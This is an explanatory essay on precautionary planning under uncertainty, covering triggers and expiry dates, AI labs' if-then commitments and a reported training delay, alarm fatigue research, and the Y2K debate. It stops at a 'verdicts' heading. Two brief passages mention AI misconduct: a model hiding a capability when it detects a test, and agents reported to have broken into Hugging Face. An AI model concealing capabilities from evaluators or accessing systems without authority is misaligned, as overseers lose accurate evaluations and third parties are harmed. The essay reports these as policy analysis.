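WHO adopted a no-regrets policy in its 2013 Emergency Response Framework. At the start of an emergency, it sends its country office a predictable level of staff and money, and blames nobody if this turns out to be more than was needed. WHO does this because it judges that sending too little at the start does more harm than sending too much.

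This approach works best for resources that an organisation can withdraw. If it sends twenty more epidemiologists than it needs, they can go home after a month, and the error costs a few salaries and flights. The same reasoning wouldn't have justified vaccinating 40 million people in 1976, because vaccination can't be reversed.

The policy also depends on someone recognising an emergency. Guinea confirmed its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, even though the policy had been in place for a year. A hospital that adopts a similar rule for AI incidents should specify who may invoke it, how much they may spend without further approval, and when the spending stops.

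### Writing a staged plan

A staged plan separates preparing from deploying. Each later step has a trigger, which is an observation agreed in advance that starts or stops the step; an owner, who must act when the trigger occurs; and an expiry date, after which the plan lapses unless someone renews it. The bank's plan might look like this.

| Step | Trigger | Owner | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
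| Buy fundamentals | The warning itself | Head of security | Progress review after three months |
| Test the targeted measure and agree a price, for $1 million | The warning, if installation would otherwise take too long | Head of technology | The supplier's offer lapses after 12 months |
| Buy the targeted measure, for $10 million | An attack of the described kind on another bank, confirmed by investigators | Chief risk officer, within two days | Review six months after installation |
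| Let the offer lapse | No such attack within 12 months, or a fix that removes the weakness | Chief risk officer | Record the reasons |

The bank can check whether a trigger is strong enough to raise its estimate from 10% to the 18.5% threshold. The odds must rise from 0.11 to 0.23, so the trigger needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2. Suppose the bank expects another bank to be attacked within the year in 40% of cases where the threat it faces is real and 5% of cases where it is not. The ratio is then 8, and such an attack would raise the estimate to 47%. A worrying newspaper article would not be enough, because it might appear almost as often for false threats as for real ones.

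If the year passes without an attack, the ratio is 0.60/0.95 and the bank's estimate falls to 6.6%. The directors can then decide whether to pay for another year of readiness. Without an expiry date, an emergency measure can continue for years because nobody has the job of ending it.

A plan also needs a rule for stopping the measure if it causes too much harm. CDC's surveillance found the cases of paralysis in 1976, but officials had not agreed beforehand how much risk they would accept. A hospital that disconnects a clinical AI system might decide in advance to reconnect it if treatment delays exceed a set number of hours.

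### If-then commitments at AI companies

AI companies have adopted a version of this method. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Like the blueprint that Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed the same year, if-then commitments do not require people to agree on when a danger will arrive. They also let companies avoid paying for heavy safeguards on models that don't need them.

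Anthropic applied such a commitment in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on planning to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model could give the level of help described in the policy, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore adopted the safeguards as a precaution, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It said it might relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

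This trigger puts the burden of proof on the company, since the safeguards apply unless it can show that the model does not need them. That is suitable when the possible harm is severe and investigating it is slow, as long as the safeguards are fairly undemanding and easy to remove. It would be much less suitable for a permanent ban, because almost nobody can rule out every danger.

The same principle appeared in *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that employees of several leading AI companies signed in July 2026. It argued that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked governments to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Governments could prepare in this way without first agreeing on when to use the tools.

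### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. No incident prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused training in July after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

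*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei proposes that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of what these steps would achieve. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar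 work by about four.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since any error in the shared model would affect both.

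The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes when those capabilities arrive. If it achieves little in that time, the announcement will have had almost no benefit. Outsiders therefore need to know what the company finishes by January.

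*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. That gives the plan a review date, but outsiders cannot check a standard based on the company's own satisfaction. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a point in its normal cycle when it needed its computers for other work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns in an interview with Fortune (2026) about earlier pauses.

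### Triggers that are vague, unmeasurable or moved

A vague trigger leaves the decision to whoever interprets it. "Meaningful help to an attacker" could describe a model that saves a criminal an hour or one that replaces a team of experts. People drafting a trigger can test the wording by asking colleagues separately whether several invented cases count. If the colleagues disagree, the trigger needs a number or a clearer example.

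Some triggers are precise but can't be observed in time. A model may perform differently when it detects a test, concealing the capability that the trigger depends on, and criminals rarely disclose which tools they used. Lifland thinks that disputed judgements about blocking dangerous models are unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment. He prefers caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than danger, but a cap might restrict harmless research or miss a dangerous advance that needed little computing. An institution can combine the two approaches by opening an investigation when computing power passes a threshold, then using the findings to decide whether to take more burdensome action.

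A trigger can also come too late. Suppose attacks of a certain kind double every month and a countermeasure takes three months to install. A bank that wants protection by the time there are 80 attacks a month has to start installing it when there are 10. It should set the trigger by working backwards from the date when it needs the protection.

Finally, people can move a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. About a week before applying its Level 3 security standard to Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One argument for such a clause is that a company's restraint protects the public less when a rival offers the same capability. But if every company has one, a release by the least careful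 developer can allow all the others to relax their requirements.

Changing a trigger is sometimes right, because the first version may have measured the wrong thing, as WHO's phases did in 2009. An institution can allow such changes but require the trigger's owner to publish the old wording, the new wording and the reason, and to get approval from someone who doesn't bear the burden of acting. It can also forbid changes while a decision under the trigger is pending.

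## The costs of false alarms and alarm fatigue

Even a well-chosen trigger will sometimes start a measure that turns out to be unnecessary. The response uses the institution's resources immediately, and its staff or the public may take the next warning less seriously.

### What an unneeded response costs at once

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. It values that time at $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour. Roughly three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area. If that share applied in those years, false alarms accounted for about $2 billion of the annual total.

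Responding to a false alarm can cause direct harm as well as financial loss. Rushed changes can break systems that were working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations. Some harm is permanent, such as the deaths from paralysis after the 1976 swine flu vaccinations.

Emergency work also displaces other work. If four hospital engineers spend three weeks on a false alarm, the hospital loses 60 working days that they might have spent on its backups. A budget that records only overtime and purchases leaves out this lost time.

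### Too many alarms, and false ones

The later harm is harder to measure, partly because people respond less to warnings for more than one reason. An analyst who receives 300 accurate alerts a day can't investigate them all. Someone who receives one warning a year has time to respond, but little reason to if every previous warning was wrong. Filtering would help the analyst, while the other person needs more accurate warnings or a better explanation of the false ones.

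Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, surveyed people in bushfire-prone parts of Australia and measured fatigue using five separate components: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* reports that fatigue reduced people's attention to warnings. Fatigue was unexpectedly highest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on. Mackie suggests that winter news stories had tired people of the subject before the official warnings began.

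People may also reject a warning because they dislike whoever issued it. In April 2026 forecasters issued a red warning for New Zealand's North Island as a cyclone approached, and some councils declared local emergencies. One mayor refused to, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) calls this "institutional trust fatigue". More accurate forecasts would probably not have persuaded the mayor.

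### What happens after false tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that were false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between areas.

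In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents within a month of severe weather about what they had done, because casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Their model implies that the odds of a resident taking any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

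Yet the residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. After adjustment for other factors, their ratings did not depend on the actual share of false warnings. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to report what they have learned, or perhaps places with many false alarms differ in some way that the model missed. Trainor and his co-authors urge significant caution about their result.

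*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and protective action in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

Older research on hurricanes and floods mostly found that false alarms had no effect either. When two hurricanes hit North Carolina in 1996, for example, evacuations did not fall for the second. Mackie points out that the researchers had not measured residents' trust before the first storm, so they could not tell whether it had changed. People also have days to check a hurricane forecast but only minutes to respond to a tornado warning, which may make past false alarms matter more for tornadoes.

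### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time, let them watch a clock, and then cancelled the shock. He measured fear by heart rate and skin conductance. Mackie reports that volunteers showed less fear the next time Breznitz threatened them, especially if the new threat resembled the cancelled one. Explaining why he had cancelled the shock did not restore his credibility.

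These experiments measured fear rather than willingness to act, and a nurse or an engineer can respond well to an alarm without feeling afraid.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested how 138 students responded to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Later work found that some people "probability match", responding to about the same share of alarms as have been true. This is a poor strategy when missing a real threat does much more harm than responding to a false one. Someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms because a quarter are true will miss three quarters of the real threats.

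*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether it is better to reduce false alarms or to state probabilities. Students played managers who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer advised them, using different thresholds for different groups.

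| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Total cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports that raising the threshold for giving advice from a 20% to a 30% chance of a freeze made no significant difference to students' trust, compliance or decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% and also stating the chance of a freeze improved their decisions by about $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice, but increased their trust only slightly.

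The comparison was somewhat unfair to the first approach, because the higher threshold reduced the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%. The students also risked losing only a few dollars. Still, the experiment supports stating probabilities, and its costs show that misses can quickly outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

### Hospital monitors and security alerts

Some hospital staff hear many alarms in a single shift. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that 88.8% of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms it examined, from intensive care units at one US hospital, were false.

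An accurate alarm can still be a nuisance if it requires no action. The Hospitalist describes a study in which Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used 210 hours of video to examine about 5,000 alarms at a children's hospital. On the ordinary ward, 59% of alarms misreported the patient's condition, 40% were accurate but required no action, and 1% required a nurse to act. In intensive care, 13% required action.

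In a later study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, researchers filmed 38 nurses as 11,745 alarms sounded. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), the nurses took about a minute to respond to the 50 critical alarms, while the median for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. The nurses could therefore usually tell which alarms mattered, so much of the delay was sensible. But they also responded more slowly near the end of the workday or when they had "chronic alarm fatigue".

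Security analysts also receive large numbers of alerts. In 2022 Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues at Oxford surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most of their unnecessary alerts to legitimate activity that resembled an attack, such as an administrator running an unusual program. A study this small can show how analysts see the problem, but not how often unnecessary alerts cause them to miss an attack.

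In a 2023 experiment by Lucas Layman and William Roden, participants judged whether simulated security alarms were real. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and when it judged an alarm to be real, it was right 47% less often. It was no worse at recognising real attacks.

The 47% drop could happen without fatigue. If people in both groups recognise 80% of real attacks and mistake 20% of false alarms for attacks, 80% of the alarms the first group calls real will be real, compared with only 39% in the second group, because the second group sees many more false alarms. The extra time is better evidence of a burden on analysts.

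When analysts dismiss a real alert, the loss can be very large. In 2013, security software alerted the American retailer Target to an intrusion, but Target's staff decided that the alert did not need immediate follow-up. The attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers.

The studies suggest that alarm fatigue is worst when the same people receive many alarms every day and have other work to do. It appears to be milder when warnings are rare and people can check them. Laboratory and field studies both find that false alarms can weaken responses, but the field results vary much more. Nobody has established how large the effect would be for a bank's directors.

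### Fatigue with AI warnings

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether repeated AI warnings weaken people's responses, so the evidence is only anecdotal. Critics accused Anthropic of seeking publicity over Claude Mythos in 2026, as others had accused OpenAI over GPT-2 in 2019. The 2026 criticism might reflect distrust built up by earlier warnings, but OpenAI faced the same accusation over one of the first such warnings.

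The evidence of overload is better for people who receive AI-written reports of software flaws. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, ended the project's cash rewards for reporting flaws. The share of reports that proved correct had fallen from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, as people submitted more AI-written reports. These figures show that the reports got worse, but they don't show whether curl's developers became more likely to overlook a real flaw.

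Mackie's research may be the closest guide to AI warnings. She distinguishes disasters that arrive soon after a warning from those that people hear about for months or years beforehand. Many AI warnings resemble Australian bushfire warnings, because the date and place of the harm are uncertain and most people hear about the danger from the news long before an authority asks them to act.

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

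The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks. It had five levels of terrorism risk: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). When the level changed, federal agencies had to take certain precautions, but the public usually received only general advice to be vigilant.

The national level never fell below yellow. Between September 2002 and December 2003 the government raised it to orange five times, each time for several weeks or less. Later it raised the level only for particular industries or places. In August 2004 it put financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington on orange alert, and officials soon acknowledged that much of the information behind the decision was years old. Commercial flights stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended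 in 2011.

In March 2003, when the United States was on orange alert at the start of the Iraq war, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security.

The alert level stayed up largely because an official who lowered it shortly before an attack would have faced severe criticism, while the burden of keeping it raised fell on cities, airports and travellers. Under the rules, alerts were subject to regular review but did not expire automatically. A level that never changes also has a likelihood ratio of 1, since people would see yellow whether or not anyone was planning an attack.

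A review panel reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system. In April 2011 the government replaced it with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no permanent level. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of a credible threat that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the threat and expires on a stated date unless the government renews it.

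By late 2015 the government had not issued any alerts under the new system. It then added a third type of message, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert. It has often replaced an expiring bulletin with a similar one. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a warning, but they may still decide that renewing it is safer.

### Adding fatigue to the threshold

The bank in the running example can include fatigue in its cost-loss rule. Without fatigue, the threshold for its targeted measure is 10/54, or 18.5%. Now suppose that a false alarm would also cost the bank $5 million through weaker responses later. It pays this extra cost only if the attack doesn't come, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The measure is then worth buying if:

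54*p* > 10 + 5(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* > 15/59, so the threshold rises to 25.4%.

The bank might estimate the $5 million by considering its next real attack. If a prompt response to that attack would save $50 million, and a false alarm now would lower the chance of a prompt response by ten percentage points, the expected loss is $5 million.

| Cost of weaker later responses after a false alarm ($ million) | Threshold for the targeted measure |
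|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% |
| 2 | 21.4% |
| 5 | 25.4% |
| 10 | 31.3% |

The figure for a first false alarm should probably be near the top of the table. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) distinguishes single false alarms from repeated ones, and says that people usually respond to the next warning as before if they understand what went wrong. LeClerc also cites research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane evacuated again in later emergencies. A bank whose last three emergency projects were all unnecessary should assume a higher cost.

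The adjustment hardly affects basic security work, such as testing backups or removing unused accounts. Staff don't need to believe that an attack is coming to do this work, so they have no reason to feel deceived if it doesn't. A bank can reduce the harm from alarm fatigue by presenting the work as maintenance.

### When fear of false alarms causes misses

Some researchers think officials worry too much about crying wolf. In 1983, Texas officials who had previously ordered an evacuation that proved unnecessary decided not to recommend one before Hurricane Alicia. According to research that Mackie cites, they feared people would accuse them of being "wrong again". Alicia killed 21 people, though nobody can know how many of them an evacuation would have saved.

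The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes a more deliberate choice by US forecasters, who had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning. This reduced false alarms, but they missed more tornadoes. The economist Kevin Simmons saw merit in the change because he had found a link between false alarms and deaths. But his 2009 paper with Daniel Sutter had also found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more of one to reduce the other.

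Misses can damage trust too. Trainor and colleagues describe research by Joseph Ripberger and others that linked both missed tornadoes and false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service. A bank that counts the trust it would lose after a false alarm should also count the trust it would lose after ignoring a true warning. In the example, that second loss of trust would have to be $22 million to bring the threshold back down from 25.4% to 18.5%. A loss on that scale is plausible for a hospital that ignored a public warning and then lost its patient records.

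The objection is strongest when officials use fatigue as a general reason to stay silent. The risk consultant Peter Sandman, whom Mackie quotes, thinks warning fatigue is real but that people often overstate its dangers. He also believes people understand that a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a disaster nobody warned them about. An official who wants to withhold a warning because of fatigue should therefore estimate the harm fatigue would do, as the bank did, and compare it with the harm the warning could prevent.

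### Designing warnings that people still heed

Graded levels let a source report a possible danger without sounding its loudest alarm. The colour-coded system had five levels and still failed, so the levels must differ in what they ask people to do. A health agency that warned hospitals about AI-assisted attacks on infusion pumps might use these:

| Level | Evidence | What hospitals should do | Expires after |
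|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A model can attack the pump in a test | Find out whether they own the pump | 90 days |
| Alert | Attackers have used the method somewhere | Restrict network access to the pump within a week | 14 days |
| Emergency | Attacks on hospitals are under way | Disconnect the pump from the network and monitor patients by hand | 72 hours |

The agency should also state how uncertain it is. If it gives each of ten independent warnings a 20% chance of coming true, there is about an 11% chance that none will, so a run of false alarms does not necessarily mean that its estimates were wrong. Sandman compares making a good warning to buying fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house didn't burn down.

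But stating a low probability can backfire. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, the cost of a missed freeze made salting worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. A warning about an unlikely but severe attack should therefore include the probability, the likely loss, and a recommended action.

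Explaining false alarms did not restore credibility in Breznitz's experiments, but *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) argues that clear explanations can limit the damage. These conclusions may differ because Breznitz measured fear, while emergency managers care whether people act. An explanation takes little effort and gives the source a chance to correct its methods, so it is worth giving even if the benefit is uncertain.

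An all-clear should come quickly and through the same channel as the warning. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a phone alert that a ballistic missile was approaching, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. The agency had no cancellation message ready. A hospital group can write its cancellation message when it writes the warning, and decide then who may send it.

Guidance on handling alarms can help people respond to them, though perhaps not by much. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of effective responses by intensive care nurses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual. More than half of their responses were still ineffective, so hospitals also need to reduce the number of alarms.

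Institutions would also receive fewer warnings if fewer authorities sent them. In 2026, a bank in London could read much the same advice about frontier AI from five authorities. The authorities could agree that one of them will issue each warning and the others will add only what their own institutions need. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves responses. It would make the chosen authority's mistakes more damaging, so the others should remain free to disagree in public.

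## Judging a response after nothing happened, as with Y2K

A successful defence can look like a response to a false alarm, a problem known as the preparedness paradox, so an institution may dismantle defences that worked. Conversely, a department that prepared for an imaginary threat can claim that it prevented a disaster.

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the best-known example. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to stop computers failing on 1 January 2000, and few serious failures followed. People still disagree about whether so much spending was necessary.

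When a date passes quietly, the places that prepared least provide the best evidence of whether the fault was serious, as long as nothing else protected them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer starts with a 50% belief that the fault was serious, meaning that it would have caused widespread failures if everyone had ignored it. If the fault was not serious, the date would pass quietly everywhere. If it was serious, the date might still pass quietly 90% of the time in a well-prepared country, but only 20% of the time in a country that did nothing. By Bayes' rule, a quiet new year lowers the observer's belief to 47% in the first case and to 17% in the second.

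### The two-digit year

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive and many records had to fit on 80-column punched cards, so programmers left out the century and wrote 1965 as 65. Martyn Thomas (2017) explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that this caused errors when a program compared dates on either side of 2000. A policy running from 1996 to 2000 seemed to last minus 96 years, because the program subtracted 96 from 00. In 1992 a school invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to join a class of four-year-olds because its records gave her year of birth as 88.

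Programmers could repair a system by expanding every year to four digits. They could also use a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the problem, and some of the systems repaired this way failed in 2020. Many organisations replaced their old systems instead of repairing them.

Most individual repairs were simple. The hard part was finding every date, including those in the small computers embedded in lifts, medical devices and factory machinery.

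### An unquantified warning with a date

The computer scientist Bob Bemer noticed the Y2K problem in 1958 and spent the next two decades trying to interest others in it. Peter de Jager's 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" reached a wider audience. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to check their systems, and in February 1998 President Bill Clinton created a council to coordinate the American response.

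Although the date of the Y2K problem was known, nobody knew how severe or widespread the failures would be. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's committee on Y2K, said he could not tell whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. A National Academies study of the US Air Force quotes one participant as saying, "People couldn't quantify the risk". Some military organisations responded by tolerating no risk, so staff had to pursue purely theoretical problems.

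Forecasts for embedded chips were especially poor. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. A British government report had put the number of embedded systems worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996. At the forecast rates, between 140 million and 210 million of those would have failed, compared with 70,000 at the later rate.

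A small random test could have exposed the error much sooner. If 2% of chips were faulty, a random sample of 200 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one faulty chip. Chips varied widely, so each industry would have needed its own sample, but that would still have been cheaper than checking every device.

### What it cost

The American and worldwide estimates below come from the Senate committee's report, and the British figures from the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000).

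| Who spent the money | Estimate | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The world | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| The world | $320 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a research company |
| The United States | $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
| The United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| The United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, a consultancy |
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | US Office of Management and Budget |
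| UK Ministry of Defence | £150 million | UK government |
| UK Inland Revenue, the tax authority | £30 million | UK government |

The figures for single departments are probably more reliable than the totals, because a department can add up its own spending. Organisations had no common definition of a Y2K cost. Many estimated theirs at about $1 per line of code, but Thomas reports that automated tools eventually cut the cost to a few pennies a line. The totals may also include computers that organisations would soon have bought anyway.

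### The case that much of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that most spending specifically on Y2K was unnecessary. He favoured repairing systems only after they failed ("fix on failure"), except for critical systems that must run continuously.

His main evidence is the lack of trouble in places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Neither country suffered serious failures, nor did most of the small firms and schools that had not prepared.

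Quiggin also thought that events in 1999 should have calmed people. Gartner had forecast that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, as accounting systems began to process dates in 2000, yet he found no reports of critical systems failing. If there had been ten critical failures to come, each with a 35% chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been about 1%. With only two to come, it would have been 42%. The absence of reported critical failures in 1999 was therefore good evidence against a catastrophe but weak evidence against a few serious failures. It was also of little use for predicting failures in embedded systems, which Gartner expected to peak at midnight on 31 December.

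Ross Anderson's *The Millennium Bug* describes a survey of departments and colleges at Cambridge University. None of the faults found by mid-December 1999 would have seriously affected operations, even if staff had ignored them until January. The university had 7,000 employees and a turnover of £300 million, and it spent less than £200,000. Anderson published these findings two weeks before 1 January 2000, so hindsight can't have influenced them. But Cambridge had inspected its systems and replaced some of them, mostly medical devices, so its experience supports checking first and repairing selectively rather than doing nothing.

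### How protected the unprepared were

Italy spent less on Y2K than the United States, but it did more than Quiggin's account suggests. IDC's figures, which Thomas quotes, imply that in 1999 Italy spent about $97 for each telephone line and the United States about $195. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has, and the United States had started earlier, so the difference in total spending was probably larger.

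The Senate committee gives several other reasons why countries that started late did well. They repaired more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using tools and experience from countries that had started early. Multinational companies fixed their foreign offices and put pressure on local suppliers. Some organisations turned their computers' clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty. According to The Spectator, large vendors such as Microsoft and Novell also released patches that protected customers in any country who installed them.

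Quiggin answered some of these objections. He argued that if engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, other countries' work could not have saved Italy, and that if it could have, Australia should have copied Italy and waited. He also called it absurd to say that Italy escaped because it had few computers, and pointed out that countries with older systems should have had more trouble.

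The first answer is a strong objection to the forecasts for embedded chips, but it is less convincing for faults in widely sold software, which a vendor could fix once for everyone. The second is a good argument for one country to wait, but not for every country to wait, since somebody had to write the patches and tools.

Suppose patches, late repairs and simpler systems gave a country like Italy a 60% chance of a quiet new year even if the fault was serious. A quiet new year there would lower the observer's belief that the fault was serious from 50% to 37.5%, not to 17%. Ten such countries would not be ten independent tests, because many relied on the same patched products.

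### Faults that testers found

In mid-1998 engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set the reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried the same test at a car factory in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three had faults.

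Thomas's examples prove that the fault was real and could stop important equipment. They don't show how much harm the repairs prevented, because staff might have fixed a failed system within an hour. The examples are also the most striking cases, and Kraft's figures show how rare faults could be even among critical equipment.

The UK Government estimated that a failure of the Inland Revenue's tax collection systems could have cost up to ten times the £30 million spent on preventing it. As a rough test, the work was worthwhile only if the probability of failure without it was at least 10%, assuming the work would have prevented the whole loss. A department could easily justify an estimate that high if its main systems had failed in testing, but not if it had found only misprinted dates.

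### Failures that occurred

Most failures after the date changed to 2000 were minor. For example, 170 people in South Korea received a summons to appear in court in 1900, and slot machines stopped working in Delaware.

One failure was much worse. Software in nine English hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some at high risk were told that they did not need further testing. According to Thomas, the error came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition. Fix on failure works if somebody notices the failure, but a program's plausible wrong answers may go unnoticed for longer than a broken ticket machine.

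Some repairs also caused failures. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and an Australian utility that had replaced its systems in a hurry could not issue accurate bills.

The records of failures are incomplete. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had described many. Companies also kept quiet. In surveys before 2000, more than 70% said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public knew about almost none of them. This shows that faults were common, but that companies could usually fix them without much trouble.

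| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and similar countries had few failures | Much of the extra spending elsewhere was unnecessary | They also made repairs, and benefited from other countries' work |
| Small firms and schools had few failures | Fix on failure suits simple systems | They were less complex than banks or power companies |
| Tests found faults in critical systems | Owners needed to check those systems | A fault in a test doesn't show how much harm it would have done |
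| Few serious failures occurred after the date | Repairs worked, or the threat was small | Both explanations predict the same quiet |

### The verdicts

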